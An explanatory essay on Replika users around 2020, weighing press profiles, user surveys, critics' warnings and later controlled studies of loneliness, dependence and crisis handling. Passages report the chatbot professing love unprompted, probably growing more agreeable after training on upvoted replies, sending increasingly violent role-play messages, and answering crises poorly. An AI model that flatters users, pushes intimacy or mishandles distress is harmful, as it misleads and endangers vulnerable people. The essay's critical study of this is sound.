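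A month earlier, Lever had written about her for AFP as Elizabeth Francola, who had created a virtual boyfriend named Micah. AFP links her loneliness to the lockdown and the loss of her job, while the New York Times links it to the breakup and describes her as managing a team at a call center. She may have found new work in between, or the reporters may have chosen to mention different troubles.

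Francola herself told the New York Times that the app could end up "replacing real people" and that this could be dangerous. She was more relaxed with Lever. She had thought about how to manage both Micah and a future boyfriend, and did not expect a problem because Micah encouraged her to go out and test her limits.

Francola's story is good evidence that a person could feel comforted by Replika while knowing it was a chatbot, but it is little evidence of how often that happened. Reporters rarely profile people who delete an app after an afternoon, and two news organizations found the same woman, which suggests that they were drawing on a small pool of willing users. She was also recovering from a breakup, so she might have felt better by June without Micah.

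### Surveys of users

One of the earliest studies of Replika's users came out on 6 March 2020, but all its data are from before the pandemic. For *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts*, Ta, Griffith and colleagues (2020) downloaded 4,434 Google Play reviews and kept the 1,854 that mentioned some kind of social support. Of those, 77% described companionship and 45% emotional support, such as being able to confide without fear of judgment. Only 5% described bad experiences, mostly replies that were nonsensical or creepily human.

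These percentages make the app look more helpful than it would across all the reviews, because the researchers left out 2,580 that mentioned no social support. A review that only complained of boring conversations, for example, would have been excluded. As a share of all 4,434 reviews, companionship falls to 32% and emotional support to 19%. Some of the reviews may also have been fake, as the researchers acknowledged.

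In spring 2019 the same team surveyed 66 users, recruiting them through Facebook, Reddit and similar sites without paying them. Companionship was mentioned by 43 people (65%), while 23 (35%) said that Replika had made no difference to them or that they were not sure. One of the two questions, "What do you like about interacting with your Replika?", encouraged positive answers.

*Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions* (Ta-Johnson, Boatfield and colleagues, 2022) reported why people had started using the app. It almost certainly uses the same survey as the earlier study, since both had 66 respondents with the same average age to two decimal places. It therefore adds detail about those people but does not confirm the earlier result. Of the 59 who gave usable answers, 27 mentioned general interest or boredom, 19 an interest in AI, 14 loneliness and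 five a mental health problem. Far more people said they got companionship from Replika than said they had started using it for that reason.

The largest survey from the period took place in late 2021. For *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) emailed randomly chosen people from a list of Replika users and got answers from 1,006 adult students, each of whom received a $20 gift card. On a standard questionnaire, 90% of them counted as lonely and 43% as severely or very severely lonely, yet 90% also felt they had medium to high support from other people.

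About half of the students described Replika as a friend or companion. 24% credited it with changes in how they acted or thought, such as handling stress better, and 18% described interactions that resembled therapy. These groups overlapped, and 37% of students reported no benefit. Thirty students, or 3%, volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One wrote that it had almost certainly been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life" at least once.

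Thirty such statements are a strong reason to study the app further, but they can't be treated as a count of lives saved, because the students were judging for themselves what would have happened without Replika. The survey also included only people who had used the app for more than a month, so it missed anyone who quit after a bad experience in the first week.

None of these surveys had a comparison group of similar people who did not use Replika, so it is impossible to tell whether the app made students lonelier, made them less lonely or attracted students who were already lonely. Respondents had chosen both to keep using the app and to answer questions about it, and both choices favor people who liked it. Even so, about a third of respondents in 2019 and again in 2021 reported no clear benefit. The surveys asked different questions, so the similar results may be a coincidence.

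Luka's own figure was more positive. Kuyda told Lever that 80% of surveyed users said the conversations made them feel better, but the article does not give the number of people surveyed or the exact question. The company and the researchers may both have been right, since a chat can make someone feel better briefly without having any lasting effect.

### The critics and the replies

In early 2018 Astrid Weiss, who studies human-robot interaction at TU Wien in Vienna, told Futurism that nobody knew how long-term friendships with AI would affect people, because such friendships had barely existed before. She worried mainly that chatbots "don't give back the same way as humans give back." Someone who spent too much time with one could become depressed and lonely, or start to expect human friends to be as undemanding as a chatbot.

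Kuyda answered that the bot could help people connect with each other, though she did not claim that it gave anything back. If robots could meet some of our need for empathy and then help us "get more real human friendships," she asked Fong, "then why not?" She cited the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his operating system and afterwards makes peace with his ex-wife.

Some users' stories fit her hope. Leticia Stoc, a 23-year-old Dutch woman with autism, was doing an internship in New Zealand, where she knew nobody. She told Futurism that her Replika had helped her prepare to meet people, and that a friend from home thought she had become more independent. The story of Steve Johnson, an officer in the Texas National Guard, fits less clearly. He told the New York Times that he felt guilty about putting more of his emotions on his wife, and that sometimes "you want the return without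 too much investment." For him, the lack of reciprocity was part of the appeal. That may have spared his wife some strain, but it is also very close to what Weiss feared.

Laurea Glusman McAllister, a psychotherapist in North Carolina, objected that an app designed to comfort people might not help them deal with conflict in real relationships. If it only tells you what you want to hear, she told the New York Times, "you are not learning anything." Adam Miner, a Stanford psychologist who studies such bots, said in the same article, "We know that these conversations can be healing."

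Miner's point does not really address McAllister's worry, because a conversation can console someone after a fight with her husband without making her any better at handling the next one. Francola's experience addresses it more directly, because she argued with Micah and said that he helped her see her own faults. But Luka later trained Replika on upvoted replies, which probably made it more agreeable and McAllister's worry more relevant.

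Richard Yonck, who wrote a book on emotional AI, warned in Futurism that a bot that copied its user's speech and thinking too closely could deepen that person's anger, isolation or even xenophobia. Luka had by then moved away from building a copy of the user, but Replika still picked up people's verbal habits.

Kuyda conceded part of this in 2020. "Certain things you can't control fully," she told the New York Times, adding that the bot sometimes gave advice that went against a therapeutic relationship. Luka told users that the app was a work in progress and that they could flag anything they disliked. Flagging is a reasonable way to find rude or nonsensical replies, but it is much less likely to catch a reply that feeds a bad mood, because a person who is angry at the world may be glad when the bot agrees.

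New York Magazine's 2023 article *The Man of Your Dreams* reports a later case that resembles what Yonck described. Margaret Skorupski, a New York woman in her 60s, used her Replika to vent negative feelings, a bit like a journal. Its role-play messages became increasingly violent, and she eventually got rid of it with the help of a women's group. Her experience shows that the problem could occur, though not how often, and she may have been using a newer model than the one Yonck had in mind.

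Yonck also doubted that any chatbot was ready to help a person in deep distress. "I don't think we're anywhere near close enough," he said. Kuyda replied that Replika was a friend, not a therapist. The app sent people to crisis hotlines when it detected certain words, but she admitted to the New York Times that it might still respond badly to someone with suicidal thoughts.

Luka's marketing made it less clear whether Replika was a friend or a therapist. The 2019 tagline promised an AI "for mental wellness," and New York Magazine reported that early users could pay extra for chats designed, according to Kuyda, by clinical psychologists from UC Berkeley. A disclaimer also does not stop people from bringing serious problems to a bot, especially if they find it easier to talk to than a person. In a 2014 study described by Futurism, soldiers revealed more negative emotion to an animated interviewer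 when they believed a computer was running it. If Replika had the same effect, users would have told the app things they told nobody else, and a poor answer would have mattered more.

### Romance

In a March 2018 article based on an interview with Kuyda, Fong wrote that Replika did "not at all aspire to become your lover," which matched how the company was then describing the app. Two years later, users could choose a role for their Replika: friend, romantic partner, mentor or an option to see how things went. Kuyda told Lever that Luka had not designed the app for romance but had adapted it after some people began using it that way. She said that conversations with clinical psychologists and users' own stories had persuaded the company that this helped people cope with isolation.

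New York Magazine later reported that Replika looked like a therapy app when it launched in 2017, but that people "almost immediately" started using it for sex, and that Luka added features to suit them.

The magazine gives no number for those first users. The best early figures come from the 2019 survey, in which 10 of 59 people (17%) told Ta-Johnson and colleagues that they discussed sex or intimacy with their Replika, and seven (12%) mentioned love. Hobbies and entertainment were much more common, at 42%. Some people probably left sex out of their answers, so the true share may have been higher. Romantic and sexual use was therefore well established before the lockdowns, but nothing suggests that most people used the app that way.

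Replika was encouraging romance before Luka offered it as an option. Kuyda's account, in which users led and the company followed, omits this. In early 2018 Benjamin Shearer, a single father in Florida, told Futurism that his Replika said every day that she loved him. It mostly made him realize that he wanted a real girlfriend. A Google Play reviewer quoted by Ta and colleagues was "really freaked out" when a Replika confessed to liking them. Neither person described asking for these messages, which came from a system Luka had built.

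Some people had both an AI partner and a human one. Conrad Arkham, a 29-year-old bartender in Tennessee, told Lever that his Replika, Hannah, did not conflict with his relationship with his girlfriend, who had a Replika of her own. Denise Valenciano of San Diego, however, left her boyfriend within two months of downloading the app and told New York Magazine that she was "happily retired from human relationships." She described her past relationships as toxic and said that she had been sexually abused, so it is hard to call her decision simply a loss.

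Luka also gained a financial interest in romance. By the time of the magazine's article, most subscribers chose a romantic relationship status, a paid feature. Kuyda's public position had also changed. *Replika in the Metaverse*, a 2022 paper, describes a BBC Radio 4 interview in which she defended romantic relationships with Replika as important to many users, including people with disabilities who needed a connection.

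### What later research supports

Researchers have since tested some of these hopes and fears by using control groups or following the same people for months. Most of their studies were of other chatbots, and all involved newer models than the one Francola used, so they can only suggest how Replika affected people in 2020.

The best-supported claim is that talking to a companion chatbot makes people feel less lonely for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a 2024 paper, describes experiments in which a chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person and better than watching YouTube videos. Participants who used one for a week felt less lonely after each session. Francola reported much the same after her first days with Micah.

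Whether Replika brings lasting relief is less clear. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they perceived on their relationships. Replika users reported more desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but the difference had gone by the end.

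Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had improved their relationships, but their scores on a separate social health questionnaire were no more likely to change. The same may have been true of some enthusiastic users in the earlier surveys, who also reported what they believed the app had done for them.

The trial is the best available test of Replika, but it has limits. The researchers paid people to use the app, whereas Francola kept using it by choice. The chatbot group had 78 people at the end, so the trial could also have missed a small effect. A preregistered study by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues compared a highly supportive chatbot with a human stranger, and beSpacific reported the result under the headline *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

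Some studies support the fear that bots would replace people, but most of them cannot establish cause. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented personas, and 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, those who used chatbots more intensively tended to spend less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people tended to have lower well-being, though the links were weak. The researchers measured all three at the same survey, so losing touch with friends may have led people to the chatbot instead of the other way around.

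Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed about 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times in a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, their paper on the study, reports that more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. Feeling less connected, on a broader measure, also predicted more chatbot use later.

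*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Reddit posts of 1,984 Replika users with those of similar people who posted about other chatbots, voice assistants or neither. In the year after their first post in a Replika forum, the Replika users' language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts increased more than any comparison group's.

Users may have talked to Replika before they first posted about it, though, and some may have joined a forum because something had gone wrong. The researchers also identified users from posts written since January 2023. In February 2023, Luka suddenly restricted sexual content, and some users mourned their bots as if they had died. Distress over that change, which the comparison groups did not experience, may explain part of the increase.

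Evidence on dependence is mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that four weeks after the Replika trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different voices and conversation types for four weeks and found no significant effect of either on loneliness or emotional dependence. Everyone in that experiment used a chatbot, so it could not show whether people would have done better without one.

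These trials suggest that an ordinary person who tries a chatbot for a few weeks is unlikely to become dependent on it. They are less informative about people who seek one out and keep using it for years. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, covered 119 articles and found that dependent use is correlated with symptoms of poor mental health, though, as with loneliness, it is unclear which came first. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Companionship*, studied people who used Replika or ChatGPT for more than three hours a week and found that they could be deeply attached to a chatbot while denying that it had real human qualities.

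Yonck's worry about crises has held up best. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review, cites a test by Pichowicz and colleagues in which none of 29 commercially available chatbot agents responded adequately to a crisis. The review suggests that the 30 students in Maples and colleagues' survey may have benefited because chatbots eased their loneliness and helped them manage their emotions, rather than because the bots handled emergencies well. If so, Replika could have helped some suicidal users over weeks of ordinary conversation and still been unreliable when they needed urgent help.
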